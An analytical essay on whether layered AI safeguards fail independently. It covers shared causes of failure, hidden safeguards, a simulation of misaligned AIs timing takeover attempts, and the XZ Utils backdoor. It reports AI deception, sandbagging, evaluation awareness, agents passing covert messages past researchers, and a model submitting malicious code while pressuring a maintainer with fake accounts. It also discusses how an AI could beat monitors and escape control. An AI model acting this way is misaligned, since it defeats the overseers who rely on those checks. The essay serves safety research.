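Anthropic multiplies probabilities, but it doesn't assume independence. Its risk report of August 2026 divides misalignment into a known kind, an unknown kind that affects a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and an unknown kind that appears only in particular situations. For each kind, it combines roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would tend to cause, and how likely the company's safeguards are to miss it. The last estimate depends on the kind of misalignment. Anthropic thinks it would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the known and situation-specific kinds, but is noticeably less confident about the unknown kind that is present almost everywhere. Multiplying conditional probabilities like these is sound if the estimates are good.

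Much of the argument rests on the premise that current models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. This premise supports the estimate that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, because Anthropic hasn't seen any and thinks it would have. It also supports the estimate that the company would catch a model attempting harm. If the premise is false, both estimates are too optimistic.

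Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that if the premise is true, there is a 1% chance of severe hidden misalignment and a 10% chance that the safeguards then fail, for a total risk of 0.1%. If the premise is false, those chances are 20% and 80%, for a total risk of 16%. An observer who is 95% sure of the premise should put the overall risk at about 0.9%, nine times the risk if the premise is true. Nearly nine-tenths of that 0.9% comes from the 5% chance that the premise is false.

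Anthropic argues for the premise rather than assuming it. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave reasons why the model couldn't undermine the tests of its alignment, including limited opportunity for collusion. It also considered whether sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) could make the model's abilities look weaker than they were. Critics would therefore do better to argue that a model could have strong covert capabilities without Anthropic knowing than to accuse the company of forgetting about shared causes. Arguments that rely on a model's limits also weaken as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the company's later report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for high-stakes misalignment from "very low" to "low".

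Another step in Anthropic's August argument is easier to criticize for assuming independence. Anthropic expects that a model attempting serious harm would usually try many times, that many of these attempts would be visible to monitors, and that the company would catch at least one. Barak makes a similar point about people who misuse AI: an attacker can defeat a model's refusals by getting one answer, but has to evade detection on every query.

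How much repeated attempts raise the chance of catching a model depends on whether the attempts fail independently. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each of 20 independent attempts, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one. But if the model has found a trick that gets past the monitor every time, 20 attempts are no more likely to expose it than one. This can happen even if every other safeguard is independent of the monitor.

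### When silence matters

The charge that defenders of layered safety multiply failure probabilities as if they were independent is therefore mostly a strawman. Millidge rejects independence outright, Google DeepMind and OpenAI take steps to reduce dependence, and Anthropic estimates how its safeguards would perform if alignment had already failed. OpenAI's earlier statement and Barak's essay don't discuss independence, but their modest claim that several layers are better than one doesn't require it.

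The criticism does apply when someone uses that modest claim to decide that a system is safe enough. Suppose a committee will release a model only if the chance of joint failure is below 10%. It knows that each of the model's three safeguards fails 40% of the time, but not how their failures are related. One member multiplies the rates, gets 6.4%, and votes for release. Another does no arithmetic but votes the same way because three layers feel like plenty. If a shared cause defeats all three safeguards 10% of the time, and they otherwise fail independently, the true figure is 13.3%. Both members are then wrong, although only the first assumed independence.

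A critic who assumes perfect dependence can make the opposite mistake. That assumption puts the chance of joint failure at 40%, so the critic would reject the model even if the true chance were 7%. To decide well, the committee needs to know how often each safeguard fails once the others have, and whether the layers on its list are working. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers (automatic filters) for eleven months, and it revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk.

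## What could make different safeguards fail for the same reason?

To estimate how often a model's safeguards would fail together, a developer needs to know what could defeat several of them at once. People on both sides of the debate have suggested at least six shared causes: an AI that plans against every safeguard, deception, safeguards built from similar AI models, collusion between AIs, mistakes that all the designers make, and commercial pressure on the developer. Each threatens some safeguards much more than others.

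### Searching for a plan that beats every layer

Suppose three independent layers each stop 99% of the harmful plans an AI might come up with. A random plan has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past all three. But if the AI can consider ten million plans, about ten of them will get past all three. If it can identify one of those ten, it will beat every layer on its first attempt, even though the layers share no flaw. The common cause is the AI's choice of plan, so the argument applies even to layers that engineers deliberately made different.

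The AI may not need ten million candidates, since it doesn't have to choose them at random. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how, when developers penalise the plan an AI ranks highest, the AI may next choose the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. Each penalty then steers the search towards a gap in the safeguards. This can happen without any hostility to the developers if the AI has a goal that the original plan served well.

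The search argument has three requirements:

- The AI needs many candidate plans that differ in ways that matter. With only a thousand, the chance that any of them gets past all three layers is about 0.1%.
- It needs an accurate model of every layer. An AI that understood two layers perfectly but knew nothing about the third would find about a thousand plans that beat the first two. Any one of these would still have a 99% chance of failing at the third.
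- It needs a way to check plans without anyone noticing. If it could learn only by trying them, it would need about a million attempts on average. If each blocked attempt had even a 1% chance of alerting somebody, the chance of discovery would reach 63% after 100 attempts.

If an AI could learn enough about its safeguards to search for harmful plans that get past them, that search would threaten tests, monitors, access limits and shutdown procedures. It doesn't explain why alignment training would fail, because an AI whose training had worked wouldn't be looking for harmful plans. A commenter on Arbital's *AI safety mindset* thought it reasonable to assume that a system built to maximise something may do so very well, but much more speculative to assume that training an impressive AI may produce a malicious superintelligence. The search argument depends on at least a weak version of the second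 assumption.

### Deception

An AI might also get past several safeguards by behaving well whenever people are checking. In training, it would give the answers its trainers reward, leaving them little to correct. In tests, it could rely on evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that it may be in a test. A monitor that reads its reasoning would see only what it chose to write. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, points out that the abilities a model uses to game its tests could also let it game its training.

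Experiments give some support to the idea that deception by a model could defeat several safeguards at once. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. They behaved safely until they met a trigger resembling real-world use. This behaviour could survive training on good examples, training with rewards, and training on inputs meant to provoke it.

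However, *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) notes that studying implanted deception can't show whether scheming would arise or grow in training that never rewards it. Its experiments used rewards to enforce an ordinary business rule that conflicted with a model's goals by making it less helpful to some users. The results suggest that such training can strengthen behaviour that depends on whether anyone is overseeing the model.

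A model that deceives its testers could also weaken access limits, because developers decide how much access to give a model partly by looking at its test results. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks a misaligned model might underperform in tests to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Deception doesn't by itself unblock a network connection or reveal a withheld password, but access limits are safe from it only if developers don't relax them for models that seem harmless.

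Some kinds of monitoring are also less exposed to a shared cause of failure. Taylor and colleagues think that monitoring only a model's actions, not its stated reasoning, provides basic oversight when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Methods that examine a model's internal activity don't rely on what the model reports, but they aren't yet mature enough to replace other oversight.

Several safeguards could weaken together even without deception. If changes in training or design made a model's written reasoning less informative, developers would find it harder to spot both misbehaviour during use and attempts to game tests.

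### Safeguards built from similar models

Developers typically use one frontier AI (one of the most capable models) to monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). They can also use AI models to give feedback in training or to write tests. If these models come from one family, they may miss the same problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists six things that two models with different jobs can share: training data, a common ancestor, a training procedure and vendor, tools and prompts, a method of checking, and the standard they check against.

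It also gives a formula for the effect. Let *b* be the chance that one AI makes a dangerous mistake in a given situation, and *t* the chance that a second AI misses that mistake. If nothing except the situation links them, the chance that a mistake gets through is:

P(escape) = average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when situations that are hard for one AI tend to be hard for the other. Suppose half of situations are hard and half are easy, and each AI fails 70% of the time in hard ones and 10% of the time in easy ones. Each then fails 40% of the time overall. The chance that a mistake gets past both is 25%, not the 16% you get by multiplying the averages, because both AIs fail more often in the same situations.

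Buying a monitor from another company may not help much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that two organisations with separate staff, managers and budgets can license the same model, or train their own on the same public text. A better check is to compare how often the monitor misses mistakes made by the AI it checks with how often it misses mistakes from other sources. In the example, these rates are 62.5% and 40%. Researchers have begun to measure this overlap between real models.

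Fixed rules and mathematical proofs avoid the blind spots that AI models share, for the kinds of fault they cover. For example, a program that blocks every outgoing connection works without identifying which ones are suspicious. But if an AI wrote that program, it might contain a flaw that other AIs from the same family also miss.

Safeguards with different origins still surround the same model, so they may fail for the same reason. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) suggests that an input that pushes a model away from its usual refusals may also mislead a filter that uses the model's own word probabilities and a detector that reads its internal activity. The paper treats this as something to measure, since safeguards could also fail together for other reasons, such as some harmful requests being easier to get answered.

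### Collusion between AIs

A monitor may miss a problem because it has the same blind spots as the model it watches, or it may notice the problem but not report it because the two are colluding. According to Arbital, superintelligences could probably collude in this way, since researchers have formalised how agents could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. If so, any plan that relies on setting AIs against each other has a serious problem.

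AIs have already coordinated in secret. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that OpenAI found a group of agents leaving messages for one another in an internal database during cybersecurity tests. Researchers removed that channel, and the agents found another. This is evidence that agents can get around limits on communication, but none of them was a monitor covering up for a model it was supposed to watch.

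Collusion between AIs could undermine AI monitors, AI feedback in training, and debates between AIs, but it has little effect on human raters, simple filters or a disconnected network cable. A developer could use a weaker model as the monitor, which might be unable to recognise an offer to collude but would probably also miss more misbehaviour.

### Mistakes that every designer makes

People can build many layers of protection and overlook the same danger in all of them. In a story on Arbital, a builder protects a password with a fortress, a locked room that needs twelve keys, bodyguards, and a program mathematically proven to answer only "Yep" or "Nope". The program compares each guess with the password one character at a time, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. An attacker can time many rejections and work out the password without going near the fortress.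 Every barrier works as intended, but none of them stops this attack because the builder never thought about timing.

Developers who misunderstand how an AI will behave could repeat that mistake in its training, tests and monitors. They could also write down the wrong requirements. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that every check of whether the system meets those requirements can miss such an error, even if the checkers have nothing else in common.

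Physical barriers depend less on understanding an AI's mind, but designers can misjudge them too. Arbital gives the example of a computer with no network connection whose patterns of memory use can send signals on mobile phone frequencies. Outside review makes this common cause of failure less likely because outside experts can find mistakes the designers missed, but it wouldn't help with something nobody in the field understands.

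### One company and its deadlines

The same managers may decide how long testers have, how much computing power monitors get, and how much access a model has. If a rival is about to release a better model, the managers may shorten the tests, reduce monitoring and loosen the access limits at the same time. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against racing to build AGI, argues that a race between the West and China would almost guarantee that both sides cut corners.

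Dung and Mai discuss commercial pressure in terms of a "safety tax", meaning what developers give up to make a system safe, often performance. Building only AI as weak as that of 2010 would prevent catastrophe, but few developers would accept such a large loss of performance. Commercial pressure therefore most discourages safeguards with a high safety tax, and may even favour those with a low one. For example, training on people's ratings makes a model more useful and less likely to insult customers, so companies would do it even if they weren't concerned about safety.

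Safeguards that the company can't switch off are also less exposed to this pressure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the US Congress give a board of technical experts the power to stop the project from training new models. It also proposes a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects would face less of this pressure than private companies, though a government racing another country would have deadlines too.

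### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai, who knew of no earlier study devoted to the question, compared seven techniques to see which conditions could defeat several of them:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements those ratings with the judgments of an AI that follows written principles.
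- Weak-to-strong training has a weaker supervisor train a more capable AI, in the hope that the AI will learn to do better than its supervisor.
- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that go with concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own in the world.
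- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains the AIs to match what the person could do with their help, and then repeats the process.

They judged each technique against seven failure modes, which are conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. Developers may be unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may begin pretending to be aligned early in training. AIs may collude. Narrow training, for example on insecure code, may cause emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves in many other areas. Judging work may be hardly any easier than doing it. A model may also generalise from its alignment training in dangerous ways, such as by being honest only in familiar situations.

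In this version of their table, "yes" means that the technique is prone to the failure mode.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard-to-judge work | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
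| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share nearly all their failure modes. The only difference is that RLHF isn't prone to collusion, because people provide the feedback. All three fit into the usual training process for AI models and depend on a person or an AI judging the model's work. They are also the cheap techniques, so the safeguards companies are most willing to use share the most failure modes.

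Debate and representation engineering largely complement each other. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering had missed. Representation engineering should still work under four conditions that could make debate fail: capability growth, collusion, emergent misalignment and hard-to-judge work. Only dangerous generalisation could make both fail. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, though they knew of no developer that had trained a highly capable general AI through debate. Some other combinations may be impractical, since Scientist AI needs a new design, while debate and iterated amplification rely on a model learning its abilities and its alignment together.

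The ratings are judgments rather than probabilities, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory and uncertain. The table would look the same whether a condition gave RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training a 30% chance each of failing or made all three certain to fail. With a 30% chance each and nothing else linking them, all three would fail together only 2.7% of the time when the condition arose, rather than every time.

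The table and text are also inconsistent in places. In the table, iterated amplification isn't prone to deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four failure modes instead of two and is no longer among the least vulnerable. Capability growth is listed as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, but as unclear in the table. One passage omits dangerous generalisation from the weaknesses of representation engineering, although the table and an earlier passage include it.

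The 2026 proceedings version has the same table and the same disagreements as the 2025 preprint. The conference's website changes "Safety Mechanisms" in the subtitle to "Alignment Mechanisms", which is more accurate because the study leaves out monitoring, safety tests and other control measures. Dung and Mai say these measures differ in important ways from the techniques they compared and are promising additions to a stack of safeguards. An access limit, for instance, doesn't depend on how a model generalises from its training or on whether anyone can judge the model's work. So the table probably makes failures across a full set of safeguards look more correlated than they are.

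### Does correlation matter against an intelligent adversary?

Dung told Foom, a magazine that covered the study, that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth means for AI. The reader who called studying correlation pointless thought AI safety should learn only from fields with an intelligent opponent, who can make unrelated failures happen at the same time. The article's author agreed that the criticism was valid.

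The search argument supports part of the objection, since an AI that can choose its plan can defeat layers with unrelated flaws. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a three-layer defence that stopped almost every attack by a fixed attacker but failed against one that adapted. But correlation affects how long the adversary has to search. If three layers all stopped the same 99% of plans, one plan in a hundred would beat them all. If their failures were independent, only one in a million would, so the search would take about ten thousand times as long. With a fourth independent layer, a search of ten million plans would have only about a 10% chance of finding one that worked.

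A sufficiently capable AI might still get past all the safeguards. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, Oscar Delaney argues that a strong enough attacker may get past any number of weaker layers with very little extra effort. For example, no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would stop a state's hackers if they could exploit flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Delaney would prefer one highly secure layer to many weaker ones.

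But extra layers, like the twenty home-made codes, are that easy to beat only if they share a weakness or if each stops almost nothing. The children are useless because none of them could stop a tank. If twenty independent layers each stopped just half of the attacker's plans, about one plan in a million would get through, the same as with the three strong layers. Delaney accepts that uncorrelated layers could be very useful even if each had only a small chance of blocking an attack. An intelligent adversary is therefore a reason to care more about correlation, which is nearly the opposite of the reader's conclusion.

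The reader is right that accidents are a poor way to measure that correlation. Attacks on one safeguard at a time are not much better. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things that people may mean when they say that safeguards fail together:

- An attacker can cause the same harm despite each safeguard, using a different attack on each one.
- A single attack gets past several safeguards.
- An attacker who faces the whole stack succeeds.

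None of these can replace the others. A filter that looks for odd text and one that judges meaning might each miss a prompt that the other catches. Developers therefore still need end-to-end tests like OpenAI's, however much they know about each safeguard.

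## Can a misaligned AI defeat safeguards it cannot observe?

An AI can't search for a plan that beats every safeguard unless it knows what the safeguards are. Millidge argues that in practice it wouldn't know, because developers can keep some defences secret and probing for them might trip an alarm, so the AI would have to act on guesses. Millidge makes this conditional on developers being careful, and most replies dispute that they will be, or can be.

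### The odds against three hidden safeguards

Suppose a misaligned AI has a plan that gets past every safeguard it knows about. There are three more it doesn't know about, each with a 20% chance of stopping the plan. If the three are independent, the plan succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the time. If they are fully dependent, it succeeds 80% of the time. An AI that knew about all three could have looked for a plan that avoided them, and might then have been almost certain to succeed.

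The AI doesn't know these numbers either. If it thinks the developer is equally likely to have three such safeguards or none, it should estimate its chance of success at about 76%. A developer might therefore deter an AI slightly with safeguards that don't exist, but they wouldn't stop an AI that attacked anyway.

Whether worse odds deter an AI depends on what it gets by behaving well. Suppose it values victory at 1, being caught at 0, and continued good behaviour at 0.6. It would attack with an 80% chance of winning but not with a 51% chance. An AI that gained almost nothing from good behaviour would attack at much longer odds. The writer titotal imagines one that would take a one-in-a-million chance because the prize seems so large. Hidden safeguards might stop that AI, but they wouldn't discourage it from trying. And even if a 51% chance of winning deterred an AI, that chance of catastrophe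 in an attack would be terrible for the people relying on the safeguards.

### The AI may have only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares often say that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties this phrase to the first time an AI could disempower everyone if it chose to. From then on, people depend on what the AI wants, and they may not survive a mistake. Carlsmith points out that people do sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, such as landing on the Moon. They manage it by practising in similar situations where failure does less harm. The worry about AI is that no safe situation may be similar enough.

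A misaligned AI can't rehearse a takeover against the real safeguards, and if its attempt fails, its developers will probably shut it down or retrain it. It could practise in a simulation, but the simulation would contain only the safeguards the AI had thought of. It also gets no signal telling it when to act. Carlsmith notes that the ability to take over isn't all or nothing from the AI's point of view, because any attempt has some probability of success.

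An important difference between the two problems is that even if a failed attempt stops one AI for good, later AIs can try again, and they may have read about what went wrong. If ten AIs each had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded. People would have to stop all ten, though they might learn something from each attempt they stopped.

An AI that can't win alone faces a further risk, because it needs partners and any AI it approaches might report it. Carlsmith thinks that preventing AIs from coordinating, for instance by denying them private channels, may be an important defence against those only somewhat more capable than people. He expects this to be hard against far more capable ones. He also describes a case in which many AIs grab power within a short time without coordinating, and people can't deal with them all.

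### A thousand AIs guess when to attack

titotal argues that misaligned AIs would tend to attack too early. Each has to estimate when it will have enough resources to win, and such forecasts are extremely difficult. In titotal's simulation, a thousand AIs plot separately, each waiting until it thinks it has, say, an 80% chance of victory. The correct wait is ten years. The AIs' estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds of them fall between eight and twelve.

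Most of these AIs are good forecasters, but the one with the lowest estimate attacks first. Over many runs, the first attack came most often after about 3.8 years, and never close to ten years. With only ten AIs, it came most often after about 7.5 years, and the first attacker was still almost never ready.

With three AIs, titotal reports a decent chance that the first attack comes on time and an equal chance that it comes at least four years early. The second estimate looks too high. With the stated mean and standard deviation, there is a 12.5% chance that all three wait at least ten years, and about a 7% chance that at least one attacks four or more years early.

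The simulation draws each AI's error independently. Pessimists object when people make the same assumption about safeguards. Copies of one model would not have independent errors, because they share their training and would tend to misjudge their chances in the same way. The table repeats the calculation for a thousand AIs with correlated errors.

| Correlation between the AIs' errors | Average time of first attack | Chance that no AI attacks early |
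|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 years | Practically zero |
| 0.5 | 5.4 years | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.0 years | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.4 years | 37% |
| 1 | 10 years | 50% |

(The average in the first row is below 3.8 years because a few very early attacks pull it down.)

titotal's conclusion survives a correlation of 0.5 easily. At 0.9, a thousand AIs are about as likely to wait long enough as three independent ones. Copies of a model do different work and see different information, so their errors wouldn't be identical, but nobody has measured how similar they would be. If three companies' models made up nearly all the capable AIs, the simulation with three AIs might be more realistic than the one with a thousand. Shared errors also change the kind of attack to expect. If every copy is overconfident to the same degree, all of them may attack at once, which would be harder to stop than one reckless AI.

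An early attack might also succeed. An AI needs the ten-year wait for an 80% chance of success, so one that attacked after eight years might still have a good chance. titotal accepts that some AIs might insist on near-certainty, but doubts that all of them would.

The outcome also depends on the pace of progress. In another version, developers released AIs over five years, while the time needed to prepare a successful attack fell from ten years to one. The median first attack came after 1.7 years, 7.6 years prematurely. But when titotal stretched the releases over fifty years, with the preparation time falling from a hundred years to one and the forecasts becoming very accurate, the AIs won. Early AIs, even overconfident ones, were still preparing when better ones arrived. When the preparation time started at seventy years instead of a hundred, the first attack was premature again. titotal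 also grants that the argument fails if an AI goes from harmless to unbeatable too quickly for anyone to react.

An AI can wait for better odds of success, but in the meantime its developer may replace it, a rival AI with other goals may act first, or somebody may discover its plans. If safeguards reliably stop weak or careless attackers and deter those that expect to fail, the first successful attacker is likely to be a very capable one.

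### A patient attacker and a half-second delay

The closest real case of a patient attacker meeting a safeguard they didn't know about involves people, not AI. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools included in most versions of Linux. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. In 2022 several other accounts, which investigators suspect were part of the same operation, complained about Collin's slow progress and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan gradually gained the authority to publish new versions.

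In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor. Anyone with a particular secret key could have used it to take control of many machines that accept remote logins. Jia Tan had planned for the code review that should have caught the backdoor. They disguised most of the malicious code as test data, and put the instructions that activated it in the packaged release but not in the public repository, where reviewers would normally look. Months earlier, Jia Tan had persuaded the maintainers of an automated bug-hunting service to disable a feature that might have exposed the backdoor.

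In March Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring small changes in a database's speed when he noticed that remote logins to his machine were using too much processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March, before the backdoor had reached the stable versions of most major Linux systems.

Jia Tan spent more than two years studying the known defences and beat them, but the attack failed because of Freund's curiosity. Nobody had listed that as a safeguard, so Jia Tan couldn't plan around it, which fits Millidge's argument well. Some researchers suspect that Jia Tan, despite the long preparation, hurried at the end because developers were about to change another piece of Linux software in a way that would have made the backdoor useless.

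But nobody could have assigned a probability to Freund's discovery in advance, and a developer's safety plan can't rely on that kind of luck. A faster backdoor might have gone undetected. We also know about the XZ Utils backdoor only because somebody caught it, so we can't use the case to estimate how often such attacks succeed.

An AI has since tried something similar, but more hastily. In July 2026, during a UK government cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI (2026). The maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. A known safeguard, having a person read the code, was enough in this case. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a human rejected the code and investigators found no real-world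 harm, though the test setup did not reflect commercial use.

### Which secrets are worth keeping?

Security engineers have distrusted secret defences since at least 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe as long as its key is secret, even if the enemy obtains a full description of the cipher. Keeping the key secret is easier because few people need to know it and they can change it quickly, whereas many people know the design and replacing it is expensive.

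Kerckhoffs's principle is a serious objection to relying on hidden safeguards. Their secrecy can also be a shared weakness, because if one document describes all three hidden safeguards in the example, an AI that reads it can plan around all of them. If there is a 30% chance that the AI has read the document, and reading it guarantees success, the AI's overall chance of success rises from 51% to about 66%, even if the safeguards are otherwise independent.

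However, the principle doesn't require developers to publish everything. They can design each safeguard to work against an AI that knows about it and still keep the details private in case the design has a flaw.

Defenders can also reduce how much they need to keep secret. In game theory applied to security, a defender with too few guards chooses their positions at random. The attacker may know the probabilities, and only the day's positions must stay secret, like a cryptographic key. Los Angeles International Airport began using software of this kind in 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols.

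Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors at a time and always stops a thief at the door being watched. The goods behind the first door are worth 3, and the goods behind the second are worth 1. If the guard always watches the first door, the thief takes the goods behind the second. If the guard tosses a coin to pick a door, the thief tries the first and gains 1.5 on average. The best plan is to watch the first door 75% of the time. The thief then expects to gain 0.75 at either door (3 × 0.25 or 1 × 0.75), so learning the guard's probabilities doesn't help.

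An AI developer could apply the same idea by sending a random fifth of a model's actions to expert reviewers. If the reviewers catch 90% of the harmful actions they see, a single harmful action has an 82% chance of getting through. A plan that needs ten such actions has about a 14% chance of getting through if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. The method fails if the model has a trick that always fools the reviewers, or if it can predict or read the random choices.

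Secrecy also makes safeguards harder to test, because fewer people can look for flaws and outside researchers can't study a defence they don't know about. Developers can miss gaps for months even in safeguards they know well, as Anthropic did with its classifier. One partial remedy is to have two red teams attack the same system, one with full documentation and one with only the information the AI is likely to have. If the first team succeeds 60% of the time and the second 5%, most of the protection depends on secrecy and would be lost if the details leaked.

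### How much do models know about their tests?

Models learn from public text, and researchers publish a lot about how they test models. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an evaluation of Meta's model Muse Spark by the testing organisation Apollo Research. In its reasoning, the model named Apollo and METR, another testing organisation, and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". A honeypot is a situation that tempts a model to misbehave while testers watch. It works only as long as the model mistakes it for a real situation, so it is a kind of hidden safeguard.

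General knowledge of honeypots doesn't reveal which ones a company uses, or where. But it does make models suspicious, and three recent sets of figures show how suspicious they have become.

In 96% of runs of one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This doesn't mean that the model recognised 96% of tests. If it asked itself the same question just as often in ordinary use, asking would not have helped it tell a test from ordinary use.

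Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real programming work. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. So these models can often tell a test from real work, though not reliably.

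Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 (a developer's report on a new model) describes a test in which an AI investigator examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations. A judge model scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The score was high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) criticises the card for not showing whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model also voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

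The OpenAI study offers some support for Millidge, because its models often knew that they were in a test without knowing what it was for. The test measured whether they respected warnings, but some thought it measured whether they could resist malicious instructions, which would make ignoring the warning seem right. Runs that guessed the purpose correctly passed 61.3% of the time, and those that made the opposite guess passed 22.8% of the time. All six models did worse in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so if they were trying to look good, many failed. The researchers caution that the match between tests and real cases is rough and that six models is a small sample.

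A model that misbehaved only when it thought nobody was testing it would also run a risk if it sometimes failed to recognise tests. Suppose its written reasoning reveals every test it recognises, and its chance of recognising one test doesn't depend on whether it recognised the others. Even at the highest recognition rate in the study, 83.7%, it would miss about one test in six, and 20 tests would have a 97% chance of catching it. Either assumption could be wrong. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that a Mythos model recognised tests without leaving any trace in its reasoning, and if similar tests share a feature that identifies them as tests, a model that recognises one may recognise them all.

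Anthropic doubts Millidge's premise more directly. Its models may understand how the company oversees them better than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard. Anthropic accepts that this would make it less confident that the models can't exploit gaps in monitoring. UK AISI likewise finds that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. A developer would therefore be unwise to assume a safeguard is hidden just because nobody has told the model about it.

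### When the AI writes the safeguards

An AI may know how some of its safeguards work because it wrote them. AI now writes most of the code at some leading laboratories, and that code may include monitors, access rules and tests. Millidge assumes that the AI is separated from its safeguards and can't see how they work.

In August 2026 Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The leaders of the UK AI Security Institute gave these figures in a letter to the prime minister, published on 30 November and summarised by Inc. Russia. They warn that if AIs write more code than people can check, companies will have to use other AIs to check it, and any mistakes those AIs miss could affect the next generation of models.

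A misaligned AI could use this work to leave a backdoor, as Jia Tan did. The copy that later tries to escape might not remember the backdoor, because copies of a model don't automatically share memories. But it could find a note in the code, or learn about the backdoor if the developer trains later models on that code. If it thinks like the copy that wrote the monitor, it might need neither, because it could consider where it would have hidden a weakness and look there first.

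Developers can withhold some of this information from a model. They can exclude the code for safeguards from its training data and deny it access to the monitors that watch it. They can also have people or a different model write those monitors, though a different model may share some of the first model's blind spots. Each restriction slows work that companies use AI to speed up, so they may not apply it to every safeguard. The program that selects actions for random review would be a sensible place to start, since it is short enough for a person to write and check.

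## How independent have diverse protections proved in other fields?

Engineers have measured how often protections fail together, mostly in settings where nobody was trying to defeat them. Protections that different people built separately failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but on average much less often than a single protection failed.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

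N-version programming guards against software errors by having several teams write programs for the same task without consulting one another. A computer runs all the programs and uses the majority answer. With three programs, the system still gives the right answer when one is wrong. The method relies on separate teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could use any reference book but not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared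 the answers with those of a program they trusted.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst was right 99% of the time, and the average program failed about 700 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

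Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of 0 degrees between them but forgot 180. About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

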